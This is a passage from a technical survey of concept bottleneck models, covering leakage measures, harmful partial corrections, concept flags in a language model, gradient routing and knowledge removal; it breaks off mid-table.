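For example, suppose "has stripes" and "has hooves" are independent and each is true half the time. The encoder scores stripes at 0.9 or 0.8 when they are present and 0.2 or 0.1 when they are absent, giving the higher score in each pair to animals with hooves. It scores hooves at 0.9 when they are present and 0.1 when they are absent. The two scores share 1 bit of information, and their entropies are 2 bits and 1 bit, so ICL is 1/√(2 × 1), or about 0.71.

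In this example, the extra bit is leakage into the stripes score. It is also leakage outside the hooves score, because it is a second copy of the information about hooves. Parisini and colleagues note that such copies can help a model stay accurate when it predicts a concept badly.

Both scores stayed close to zero for independently trained models with hard concepts, as they should. On a dataset of rendered shapes, two models predicted every concept and label correctly, so accuracy could not distinguish them, but the scores showed that one leaked much more than the other. Removing about a third of the concepts from the training data increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. Models with higher scores also tended to lose more accuracy after people corrected their concepts.

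Leakage can be present even when CTL is zero. If the encoder's mistakes lose 0.2 bits about the label and leakage adds a different 0.2 bits, the two amounts cancel. CTL is also computed for one concept at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of concept scores reveals. A high CTL doesn't show that the label predictor uses the information, because CTL measures only how much is present.

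### Impurity scores and cross-concept excess

An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score from 2023, uses probes instead of mutual information. Researchers train a probe to predict each true concept from each concept's learned representation and record the AUROCs in a table, *M*. They fill a second table, *M*°, the same way, using probes that take the true concepts as input instead of the learned representations. For *k* concepts, the score is 2/*k* times the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the tables' matching entries.

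Parisini and colleagues found that this score was well above zero even for hard models. It also varied widely when they recalculated it for the same model, because each calculation trains new probes. They also tested the Niche Impurity Score, a related score for information spread across several concepts' representations. It was very high for hard models and tended to be lower in models that leaked more.

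A further problem is that the Oracle Impurity Score includes each concept's prediction from its own representation. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, separate this part from the predictions of other concepts. Their measure, cross-concept excess, is the average AUROC for predicting other concepts from a learned representation, minus the same average for the true concepts. Two models with two independent concepts each show the difference:

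| Model | AUROC for own concept | AUROC for the other concept | Oracle Impurity Score | Cross-concept excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor encoder, no leakage | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Perfect encoder, strong leakage | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.3 |

Parveen and Zia tested models that predict whether a lung nodule is malignant from six radiologist-rated features, such as margin and texture. In all five models they analysed, more than half of the squared impurity score came from how badly the representations predicted their own concepts. Giving each concept its own part of the representation lowered the excess by 0.024, but the impurity score barely changed, from 0.347 to 0.349.

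Subtracting the average for the true concepts is essential here because the radiologists' ratings predicted one another with an average AUROC of 0.680. The final model's excess was 0.005 (95% interval −0.012 to 0.021), so there was no clear sign of leakage beyond these natural correlations. An average near zero could still hide leakage between some pairs if other pairs are below their natural level.

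A low excess can also mean that the representations are poor in general. In one comparison, a change to the model lowered the excess by 0.036, but it lowered the AUROC for the concepts by almost as much, 0.031. The probes use the 64 numbers from which the model calculates each concept score, while the label predictor receives only the score. Some of the information the probes find may therefore never reach the label predictor.

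### Surplus accuracy and shuffled concepts

Surplus accuracy is how much more accurate the model is than the best predictor trained on the true concepts. In the experiment with odd and even digits, it is 69% − 50%, or 19 percentage points. In the experiment with a missing property, the equivalent difference in AUROC is 0.124. A clear surplus on new inputs is strong evidence that the prediction uses information beyond the true concepts, but it doesn't show whether that information came through the concept scores or a side channel.

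There can be no surplus if the true concepts fully determine the label, even if the model ignores them and uses a side channel. The choice of comparison predictor also matters. Parisini and colleagues gave models a linear label predictor for three tasks in which the label was a nonlinear function of the concepts. Linear predictors trained on the true concepts reached only 69% to 86% accuracy, and leakage was higher than in matching linear tasks in seven of nine comparisons. The encoder seems to do part of the label predictor's calculation and pass the result on in its scores. Comparing the model with the best linear predictor could reveal this, but comparing it with the best predictor of any kind would miss it, because a nonlinear predictor could calculate the label from the true concepts.

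*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) measures shuffled-concept accuracy. Park shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so they no longer carry information about the image or its label, and retrains the model from scratch. If its predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance.

With shuffled concepts on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, a hard model and Park's model, which both use binary concepts, scored 1.0%. A model that represents correlations between concepts scored 5.0%. A label-free model scored 65.3% with shuffled concepts and 64.8% with the correct ones. It learns its concept scores from CLIP, which rates how well a caption fits an image, and passes them on as continuous numbers. Its 892 concept scores evidently preserved enough of the image to identify the object, whatever the concepts were called.

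This is strong evidence about what a design allows, but weaker evidence about how much the original model leaks, because the original model had useful concepts to learn from and the retrained model did not.

### A model with almost no measured leakage

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that shows how badly the two mutual-information scores can mislead. The benchmark generates pictures of fictional robots, called Glorps and Drents, from a known rule. Because the researchers know which body parts determine a robot's type, they can leave out a concept and trace the effects.

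One part of the rule is whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. In one version of the task, the concept list instead included six specific foot shapes seen in training, while 40% of the test robots had other shapes. All six foot concepts were false for those robots, so even correct concept values were not enough to determine whether their feet were pointy.

The researchers trained four kinds of model on this version, including a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector, a probabilistic model, which uses a distribution over vectors, and an energy-based model, which learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together. They measured leakage in one training run of each model. In a separate test over ten runs, they replaced some of each model's concept outputs with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding leaves each yes-or-no answer the same, so a loss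 of accuracy suggests that the model had been using information beyond those answers.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

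Until someone intervenes on a concept, the energy-based model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. It appears to have almost no leakage because the two scores measure only the concept predictions, which can be free of leakage if the label doesn't depend on them. Replacing the concept outputs made the model switch to predicting from concepts, and its accuracy fell by 6 points on the affected robots. Some of that fall may have occurred because the model's path from concepts to label is weaker, so it doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on the image.

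The standard model showed the opposite mismatch. Its concept scores contained some extra information about the label, but its label predictor had learned from true concept values, and rounding the scores did not make its predictions worse.

Concept embeddings can also contain information in a form that the label predictor can't use. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet predicted from the concept embeddings whether other such robots had pointy feet, with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on robots with unfamiliar feet across four runs. The label predictor was also trained only on robots with familiar feet, and it made little use of the information. A leakage measure based on the first probe would have greatly overstated how much of the information the label predictor used.

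### Which leakage each measure detects

In the table, leakage outside the feature includes information about the label or the concept that reaches the label predictor without passing through the feature.

| Measure | Into the feature | Outside the feature | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts-task leakage score | Yes, about the label | No | Leakage offset by concept errors |
| Interconcept leakage score | Yes, about other concepts | Only in other concepts' scores | Side channels |
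| Oracle Impurity Score | Yes, but mixed with poor concept learning | Only in other concepts' representations | Side channels and extra information about the label |
| Cross-concept excess | Yes, about other concepts | Only in other concepts' representations | Side channels, and pairs that cancel out |
| Surplus accuracy | Yes, but can't separate it from leakage outside | Yes, but can't separate it from leakage into | Any leakage when the true concepts determine the label |
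| Shuffled-concept accuracy | Yes, but can't separate it from leakage outside | Yes, but can't separate it from leakage into | How much the original model relies on leakage |
| Random concepts or random side channel | No, because extra information moves with the scores | Yes | A weaker copy that the concepts override |
| The model's own rounded answers | Yes | Only if the replacement also cuts off the other path | A side channel that stays connected |

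## Judging whether leakage undermines corrections to a model

The measures in the previous section detect leakage but don't show whether it does harm. Espinosa Zarlenga sorts the usual objections to leakage into three groups: it makes people's corrections unreliable, it leaves explanations incomplete, and it lets models learn shortcuts that nobody sees. He disputes the first two.

### The case against leakage

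Corrections can go wrong in two ways, depending on where the extra information is. If it is in a concept score, correcting that score deletes it. In the zebra and tiger example, confirming that a tiger has stripes raises its stripes score from 0.8 to 1, which is above the cut-off of 0.85, so the model calls it a zebra. Doing this for every animal lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though every correction is true. Park found this kind of failure in the label-free model that had done well with shuffled concepts. Giving it the true concepts sharply lowered its accuracy, while models without leakage improved.

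If the extra information is in a side channel, correcting a concept doesn't remove it, so the prediction may hardly change. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares a concept embedding model with a model that bypassed its concepts less, using CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. The second model's accuracy rose more when it was given true concepts and fell more when it was given wrong ones. The paper treats this as evidence that the model responds to changes in its concepts, not as a direct measurement of leakage.

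Unfamiliar inputs provide stronger evidence. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) added noise to bird photographs and then corrected every concept. After the corrections, a standard bottleneck was as accurate as on clean photographs, because each correction sets a score to a constant and the label predictor no longer receives anything affected by the noise. Concept embedding models remained significantly less accurate on the noisy photographs, because their vectors contain other information from the photograph, which the noise corrupted and the corrections don't remove. A doctor might face the same problem with an X-ray that she can read but the model can't.

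The objection about explanations is that if a prediction uses information beyond the concepts, a user who sees only the concept scores can't reconstruct how the model reached it. Shortcuts are a special case. Suppose sicker patients tend to go to one hospital, whose scanner leaves a mark on its images. A side channel could use the mark to predict disease, and the concept scores wouldn't show this. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but points out that all neural networks can learn shortcuts. A strict bottleneck would still leave less room for them.

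### Why a model may need leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's defence starts from the fact that real concept lists are usually incomplete. Even when the true concepts *C* are known, the input *X* holds further information about the label *Y* (I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) > 0). A model that uses only the concepts can't use that information, so it loses some accuracy.

His main experiment kept 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with a side channel of 500 unlabelled entries identified 73.3%. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) shows that missing concepts explain only part of this gap. Its experiments used a 22-concept version of CUB and 9 of the 85 concepts in AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal.

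| Accuracy before any correction | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear predictor given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard bottleneck | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Their model with a side channel | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On AwA2, the side channel clearly supplied information that the nine concepts lack, since the model did better than a predictor given their true values. On CUB, the true concepts were enough to identify 84.9% of the birds, so the hard bottleneck failed mostly because it predicted the concepts wrongly. The side channel added 20.3 points there. At most 15.1 of those points can come from the other birds, so at least 5 come from birds that the true concepts were enough to identify. For those birds, the side channel probably made up for wrong concept scores by carrying some of the concepts' own information.

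### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. They are easiest to state for a model with a separate side channel *R*. Here *Ĉᵢ* is the score for concept *Cᵢ*, and the subscript −*i* means all the other concepts.

**Sufficiency:** I(*Y*;*R*|*C*) ≈ I(*Y*;*X*|*C*). Once the true concepts are known, the side channel reveals as much about the label as the whole input does.

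**Localisation** holds when I(*Y*;*Ĉᵢ*|*R*,*Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*;*Cᵢ*|*C*₋ᵢ). This means that each concept score, given everything else the label predictor receives, adds about as much information about the label as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

Localisation is close to what this report calls isolation. If the side channel held a perfect second copy of a concept, the concept's own score would add nothing, and the left side of the formula would be zero.

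To encourage both conditions, he trains models with an extra loss, which this section will call the full-correction loss. It replaces every concept prediction with the true value, leaves the side channel alone, and measures how badly the model then predicts the label:

*L*_int = average of −log *p*(*y* | true concepts, side channel).

The best possible label predictor would reduce this loss to H(*Y*|*C*,*R*), the uncertainty about the label that remains when both inputs are known. This equals H(*Y*|*C*) − I(*Y*;*R*|*C*). The first term depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower this minimum only by raising I(*Y*;*R*|*C*), the quantity in the sufficiency condition.

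The proof assumes that a correction changes only the concept's own part of the representation, so it doesn't explain why localisation should follow. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks prefer simple solutions, and that using the concept values supplied during training is simpler than learning the same concepts again in the side channel. In support, he trained an ordinary network without teaching it to predict concepts, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values when computing the full-correction loss. Those neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81.

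The loss also helped some leaky models that had barely improved on the incomplete version of CUB when people corrected their concepts. With the loss, these corrections improved them strongly. Marcou and colleagues found that the size of the side channel matters too. Without the loss, their model responded to corrections when the side channel had 20 entries but hardly at all when it had 500. With the loss, it responded well at both sizes.

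The benefit of leaked information depends on corrections leaving it intact. On AwA2, jointly trained standard bottlenecks that used the full-correction loss started more accurate than the model with little leakage, but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote their scores.

To test whether leakage changes how a model uses its concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each bird species. The model with 500 unlabelled entries shared an average of 4.31 of them with a model that had almost no leakage. Two models with almost no leakage, trained from different seeds, shared 4.45. Without the full-correction loss, the overlap was only 2.01. These results are good evidence that the leaky model ranks the named concepts similarly, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions, because hundreds of small weights on the unlabelled entries can add up to a large effect.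 Randomising the values of those entries would measure that effect directly.

### A true correction that increases the error

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. They define intervention harm as the average loss after a correction minus the average loss before it, with the side channel held fixed.

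Their proof constructs a small model, which we can picture estimating car repair costs from photographs. A cracked windscreen costs $1,000 to repair and a bent frame costs $2,000. Each kind of damage appears in half of the cars, independently of the other. Only the windscreen is a named concept, and the encoder gets it wrong for 10% of cars.

The side channel holds 1 if the *predicted* windscreen value differs from the true frame value, and 0 if they match. The label predictor recovers the true frame value by treating the frame as bent whenever the windscreen value and the side channel differ. Without corrections, it is always right about the frame.

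Suppose a car has a cracked windscreen and a straight frame, so the true cost is 1, and the encoder misses the crack.

| | Windscreen | Side channel | Frame inferred | Estimated cost | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | straight | 0 | 1 |
| Windscreen corrected | 1 | 0 | bent | 3 | 4 |
| Side channel updated as well | 1 | 1 | straight | 1 | 0 |

The correction fixes the windscreen but makes the label predictor misread the side channel. The mean squared error over all cars rises from 0.1 to 0.4. In general, if the encoder is wrong with probability *p* and the unnamed damage costs *b*, the error rises from *p* to *b*²*p*, so the harm grows without limit as *b* increases.

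Localisation holds exactly in this model. The true windscreen value provides one bit about the cost, and so does the predicted value once the side channel is known. But the formula compares only amounts of information, so it doesn't detect that the windscreen score is also needed to read the side channel. In partial information decomposition terms, the information about the frame is synergistic, because neither number alone provides any of it.

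Sufficiency holds only approximately, and the approximation is poor at a 10% error rate. The photograph contains one bit about the frame, and the side channel provides 0.53 bits of it when the true windscreen value is given. Reducing the error rate to 1% raises this to 0.92 bits. If the frame costs 20 instead of 2 at that lower error rate, a correction still raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 4. The theorem doesn't cover models in which sufficiency holds exactly.

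The harm also depends on how we measure errors. The correction changes the size of the model's mistakes, but the model's estimate is wrong for the same 10% of cars before and after, so the share of correct estimates stays the same.

The theorem counts more against calling the leakage "benign" than against Espinosa Zarlenga's original argument. He had already written that no property of the representations alone can guarantee that corrections work, because whether they work also depends on how the label predictor uses the representations. The full-correction loss would penalise the repair-cost model directly, and training could eliminate the problem by storing the frame itself in the side channel.

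Another solution is to update the side channel, as in the last row of the table. Marcou and colleagues' model learns how the concept scores and the side channel vary together, and when someone corrects a concept, it shifts the side channel accordingly. This works only if the model learns a strong enough relationship between them for that input.

A linear label predictor can't make the comparison in the repair-cost model, but linear predictors can also fail after a correction. For example, a side channel can learn to offset the encoder's usual mistakes. If someone then corrects the concept, the offset remains, and the model adjusts for the same mistake twice. Verghese and colleagues likewise suggest that label predictors may learn to rely on errors in the predicted concepts.

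### Correcting some concepts but not others

The full-correction loss checks only the case in which someone has corrected every concept. A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a doctor might correct two. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish harm after full correction from harm after partial correction, and add a monotonic loss to reduce the latter:

*L*_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting *S* and *i* − loss after correcting *S*),

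where *S* is a random set of concepts and *i* is one more concept. If correcting wing colour brings the loss to 0.50 and correcting beak shape as well raises it to 0.56, the penalty is 0.06. If the second correction lowers the loss, there is no penalty. This loss can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept encoder, because a model could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions worse.

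They tested both losses on CUB with 80 lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average prediction loss by 0.0198. With the full-correction loss, the same corrections lowered it by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this share to 51.4% and the largest harm from partial corrections from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78% throughout.

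These harms are frequent but small. A loss increase of 0.0054 corresponds to the probability of the right species falling from, for example, 0.800 to 0.796, and the 51.4% includes any order in which the loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth. But these losses are averages over the test photographs, so the harm to predictions on a few of them could be much larger.

In simulations with five named concepts, Verghese and colleagues could test every order of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. Adding the monotonic loss to the full-correction loss cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%, but the monotonic loss alone was less effective at preventing harm after full correction.

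Harm also tended to be greater when the concept list explained less of the label, on CUB and, by most measures, in the simulations. Corrections are thus least reliable in the situation that Espinosa Zarlenga gives as the reason for allowing leakage.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models trained to limit the information in their concept representations became steadily more accurate as people corrected more groups of concepts. This is evidence that reducing leakage can help, but accuracy averaged over random correction orders can rise steadily even if many of those orders include a correction that lowers it.

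### Questions of fact and questions of purpose

Experiments have settled some of the factual questions in this dispute. Leakage doesn't always prevent useful corrections. Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in concept embedding models at every setting they tried, yet these models often respond well to corrections on familiar inputs. Sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee useful corrections. Verghese and colleagues randomly chose which concepts to correct, so we still don't know how much harm occurs when experts choose them.

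Researchers also disagree about what a correction should achieve. Verghese and colleagues ask that it never increase the average loss. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues make the stronger demand that a corrected model be at least as accurate as the best predictor that knows only the corrected concepts. Suppose correcting every concept raises a model's accuracy from 73% to 80% on the 22-concept version of CUB. The model meets the first requirement if its average loss doesn't rise, but it fails the second because a predictor given only the true concepts can reach 84.9%.

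People may also disagree about how strongly a model should respond to a correction. A side channel that holds a second copy of a concept can protect a prediction from a doctor's mistaken correction, but it can also stop a valid one from changing the prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no one can test whether leakage makes models less interpretable until someone defines interpretability. But we can test the narrower claim that a prediction uses only the named concepts, and his model with 500 unlabelled entries isn't designed to meet that condition. This may not matter to a birdwatcher, but a bank that has to show that its credit model ignores an applicant's sex needs to know what the side channel contains, however well the model responds to corrections.

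## Training a network to keep a quantity in one place

Most of the tests so far are for checking whether a quantity is isolated in networks that weren't trained to isolate it. Someone who controls the training can choose in advance where the network should store the quantity, but must then use the same tests to check whether it is stored only there.

### Concept flags in a language model

Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui tried this in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*. They used Phi-3-Mini, an open language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions of its residual stream as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each concept got one to four neighbouring dimensions. A flag should have a fixed positive value when the model's text requires knowledge of the concept, and zero otherwise. For example,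 the dogs flag should be positive for a text about the world's most popular pet, even if the word "dog" never appears.

They trained all of the model's parameters on 50,000 texts written by other language models, in two stages:

1. They wrote the correct flag values into the 16 dimensions at every layer while the model learned to predict the text. The model could learn to use the flags without having to produce them.
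2. They stopped writing the values in and added a position loss, which penalised the model when its own values in those dimensions were wrong.

The position loss was (*h* − *ĥ*)² averaged over layers and flag dimensions, where *h* is the model's value and *ĥ* is the correct one. The total loss was the ordinary prediction loss plus *λ* times the position loss, and *λ* grew during training. This total does not penalise a second copy of the quantity in the other 3,056 dimensions.

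The flags were reliable from layer 5 onwards. Ye and Cui then forced them on or off at every layer. When asked for a funny story, the model wrote about an inventor with no flags forced, about a dog called Rover with the animals and dogs flags on, and about an owl and a squirrel with animals on and dogs off. When asked for its favourite animal with animals off and programming on, it wrote about recursion.

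The flags clearly affect the model's output, but the evidence is eight sample completions, with no success rate over a larger set of prompts. The first training stage also taught the model to follow flags it had not set itself, so forcing them later largely repeats that training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a more explicit version of such training in Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck. In short steering phases, the developers add a concept's vector to the model's internal state and train the bottleneck to activate that concept. During these phases, they switch off the interpretability loss terms, including one for independence. Successful steering after such training is poor evidence that the concept is isolated.

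### How much remained outside the flags

Ye and Cui also trained linear probes at layer 10, before and after the flag training. The later probes could not see the flags.

| Concept | Before training, all 3,072 dimensions | After training, 3,056 dimensions outside the flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
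| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Ye and Cui attribute the drop to efficiency. Once a flag reliably supplies a concept, a dimension holding another copy would be more useful for something else, so training gradually repurposes it. The small drop for finance suggests that the flags caused most of the loss, rather than fine-tuning in general. A stronger comparison would be a model fine-tuned on the same texts without flags.

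But much of the information remained. Assuming each concept was present in half of the texts, so that guessing would score 50%, the probes kept about two-thirds of their average advantage over guessing. The figure was about a third for cats and about nine-tenths for programming. These figures may understate what was left, because the probes were linear and used an average over all positions in the answer.

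The evidence that efficiency is the cause is indirect. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 flag dimensions and to 12.22 with 128. This suggests that the model would otherwise have used those dimensions, but not that it removed copies to free others. If efficiency is the cause, the copies should keep fading with longer training and fade faster in models with narrower residual streams. Ye and Cui report neither comparison.

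The steering examples don't show whether the remaining information can drive generation. A flag value of zero means the concept is absent, so forcing a flag to zero gives the network false evidence. That evidence could outweigh a usable copy of the information elsewhere, as the swap does in the two-copy example.

A better test would use prompts that call for dogs and matched prompts that don't. The researcher would replace the flags' values at every layer with values from an unrelated text, so that the flags carried no information about the prompt, and count how often the model wrote about dogs. If the dog prompts still produced more text about dogs, something outside the flags would be supplying the concept. Equal rates would suggest that nothing outside the flags was supplying it. A strong flag can hide the effect of a weak copy elsewhere, as in the complement-swap test, so the researcher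 should also set the flags halfway between their two values and record the probabilities of dog-related words.

Even a successful flag could isolate a concept only from some layer onwards, because the model has to work out the flag from information that starts elsewhere, such as the word "dog" in the prompt. For the isolation to hold, that information has to fade, or later layers have to stop using it.

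### Why training can erode a spare copy

The efficiency argument can be made more precise for a network small enough to analyse exactly. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features, each present 10% of the time, and the hidden layer has only four dimensions. The features have to share those dimensions, so each one can disturb the reconstruction of the others.

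Suppose a feature B adds *x*_B*v* to the hidden layer, where *x*_B is its strength and *v* its direction, and B is independent of the other features. If the other outputs respond linearly, B increases their mean squared error by

(σ²/*n*) *v*ᵀ*Hv*,

where σ² is the variance of *x*_B, *n* is the number of outputs, and *H* measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training on those outputs alone therefore shrinks every part of *v* that affects them. Any part they don't respond to stays as it is.

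Samanta and colleagues tested this in 30 networks after suppressing the output for B. They trained only the other 15 outputs for 5,000 steps, and the length of B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated the training with B always absent from the input, the length stayed at exactly 0.2. B's contribution had shrunk because it interfered with the other outputs, without any penalty on B's own output.

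Even then, B had not completely disappeared. A linear probe's AUROC for whether B was present fell from 0.867 to 0.508, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.718, down from 0.931 before the original suppression. Adding noise at 10% of the hidden layer's earlier typical size reduced the tree probe to 0.506, close to chance, so the copy of B that remained after training was faint and easy to disrupt.

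This makes the efficiency explanation for the concept flags more plausible, but the comparison is limited because B is independent. A language model can use information about dogs to predict many other things, such as mentions of vets or leads, so training may preserve a copy that helps with them. That might be why information about programming, which affects almost every word of a piece of code, faded least.

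### Two features that share a direction

Features that share dimensions are also hard to remove separately. Let the unit vectors *u* and *v* be the directions of features A and B, with cosine *ρ* between them. Projecting out *v* leaves only 1 − *ρ*² of *u*'s squared length, or 19% if *ρ* is 0.9.

A slanted projection can remove B completely and leave A unchanged, but it has to stretch some other direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *ρ*²). This also amplifies small disturbances in that direction. The factor is 2.3 when *ρ* is 0.9 and 7.1 when *ρ* is 0.99. If the two features point in exactly opposite directions, no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

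Networks can learn this arrangement without anyone imposing it. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 small autoencoders and varied how often features A and B occurred together. The two features had nearly opposite directions in 13 of 240 networks when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together.

A nonlinear output can still distinguish two features that point in opposite directions. Along their shared line, the hidden layer holds *x*_B − *x*_A, so one output can respond to positive values and the other to negative ones. This works as long as only one feature is present. If both are present, the hidden value is ambiguous. For example, it is −0.3 when A is present alone at strength 0.3, and also when A is at 0.6 and B is at 0.3.

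Suppressing an output does not always remove its feature from such a network. Samanta and colleagues held the encoder fixed and trained B's output towards zero in 100 networks with opposite features. The output's AUROC for detecting B was then 0.505, close to chance. Restoring only the bias, a single number added to B's score, raised the AUROC to 0.815. For example, suppose B's presence raises its score by 0.5 but the bias is −1. The output replaces negative scores with zero, so it is zero whether or not B is present. With a bias of zero, the output is 0.5 when B is present.

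A recovered output also has to stay low when the feature is absent. Replacing the score with its absolute value made the output much larger, but its AUROC was only 0.159 because it responded more strongly to inputs without B than to inputs with B.

In networks with a smooth output function, which lets small negative values through, suppression reduced the output's typical size by about 95%, so the visible effect of B almost vanished. But the output still ranked inputs with B above those without it almost as well as before (AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.851). These networks are small and artificial, so the results show that suppression can leave a feature intact, but not how often this happens in language models.

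### Dividing a finished network into functional subspaces

Oblique projections can separate functions that look mixed in a network's individual neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) leave the network unchanged and train a matrix *Q* that maps its representation *h* to *z* = *Qh*. They divide *z* into one subspace for each of two functions and a third for everything else. *Q* can be a reordering of the neurons, a rotation, or any invertible linear map with a limit on how unevenly it stretches the representation.

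One test used ten recurrent networks with 256 units each. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal indicating which to report. Saha and colleagues trained *Q* so that a linear readout could do each function's task from that function's subspace alone. They then ran the network with one subspace deleted at every time step. Reordering and rotation produced almost no separation between the functions, but general invertible maps did separate them.

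| Subspace deleted | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Leftover | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Deleting either function's subspace mostly damaged that function's own task, a pattern called a double dissociation. To measure it, Saha and colleagues subtract the larger unintended loss from the smaller intended one. The learned maps averaged 0.261 on this index, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The map's flexibility alone therefore doesn't explain the separation.

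Deleting the leftover subspace removed about 40% of the networks' advantage over guessing on both tasks. Saha and colleagues conclude that this subspace holds task information that is either shared by the tasks or redundant. The motion result favours shared information, because accuracy fell to 50.8% after the motion subspace was deleted, and a usable second copy of the motion evidence would have kept it well above that.

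The shared information could be the context signal. A network that lost this signal and followed motion or colour at random would be right about 69% of the time, close to the observed 72%. In that case, the motion subspace might still isolate the motion evidence, but the motion task would also need the context signal. Deleting a single direction for context changed accuracy by less than half a point, but so did deleting the single directions that best predicted motion and colour. The leftover subspace is also large, with 226 of the 256 dimensions when each function gets 15, so the damage from deleting it needs to be compared with the damage from deleting random subspaces of the same size.

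### Routing gradients to chosen parts

The concept flags had to displace information the model had already learned to store elsewhere. Training from scratch could prevent other copies from forming. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some gradients depending on the training example, so that chosen data updates only chosen parts of the network. The network's forward computation stays the same.

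The first experiment used an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, with an encoding of 32 numbers. Training routed digits 0 to 4 to the top half of the encoding and digits 5 to 9 to the bottom half, and penalised large values in the encoding. Separating the data is not enough, because an autoencoder trained on only one group of digits can encode the other group well.

Cloud and colleagues checked the result by training a new decoder on each half alone, which amounts to a nonlinear refit check. The decoder for the bottom half reproduced digits 5 to 9 but gave nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is good evidence that the bottom half had lost most of the information that distinguishes digits 0 to 4 from each other. But that nearly constant image still reveals that the digit is between 0 and 4, so the bottom half can show which group a digit belongs to without encoding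 the digit itself.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became aligned with that entry, although the researchers had not routed their gradients there. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that the routed part starts to help with related data, which reduces the errors that would otherwise train other parts of the network to learn the same thing. Absorption resembles the efficiency argument, except that it prevents a second copy from forming instead of eroding an existing one.

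They also routed 20 words related to virology to chosen neurons in a larger model, then deleted those neurons. Prediction loss rose by 1.687 on virology texts and by even more, 1.939, on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and two virology examples, loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology texts, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. These results suggest that the neurons held some knowledge specific to virology, along with much that the model needed for other text.

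In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version for removing unwanted knowledge. When training on text labelled as unwanted, they update only a dedicated set of weights. When training on text labelled as safe, they set those weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. When training on unlabelled text, they update all the weights. After training, they delete the dedicated weights.

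The researchers trained models on English and Spanish stories and measured how much Spanish from unlabelled texts leaked into weights not meant to hold it. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. This method required 6% more computation for the same general ability. To test the removal, they retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a normal model did.

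| How biology was removed | Biology text needed to relearn it |
| --- | --- |
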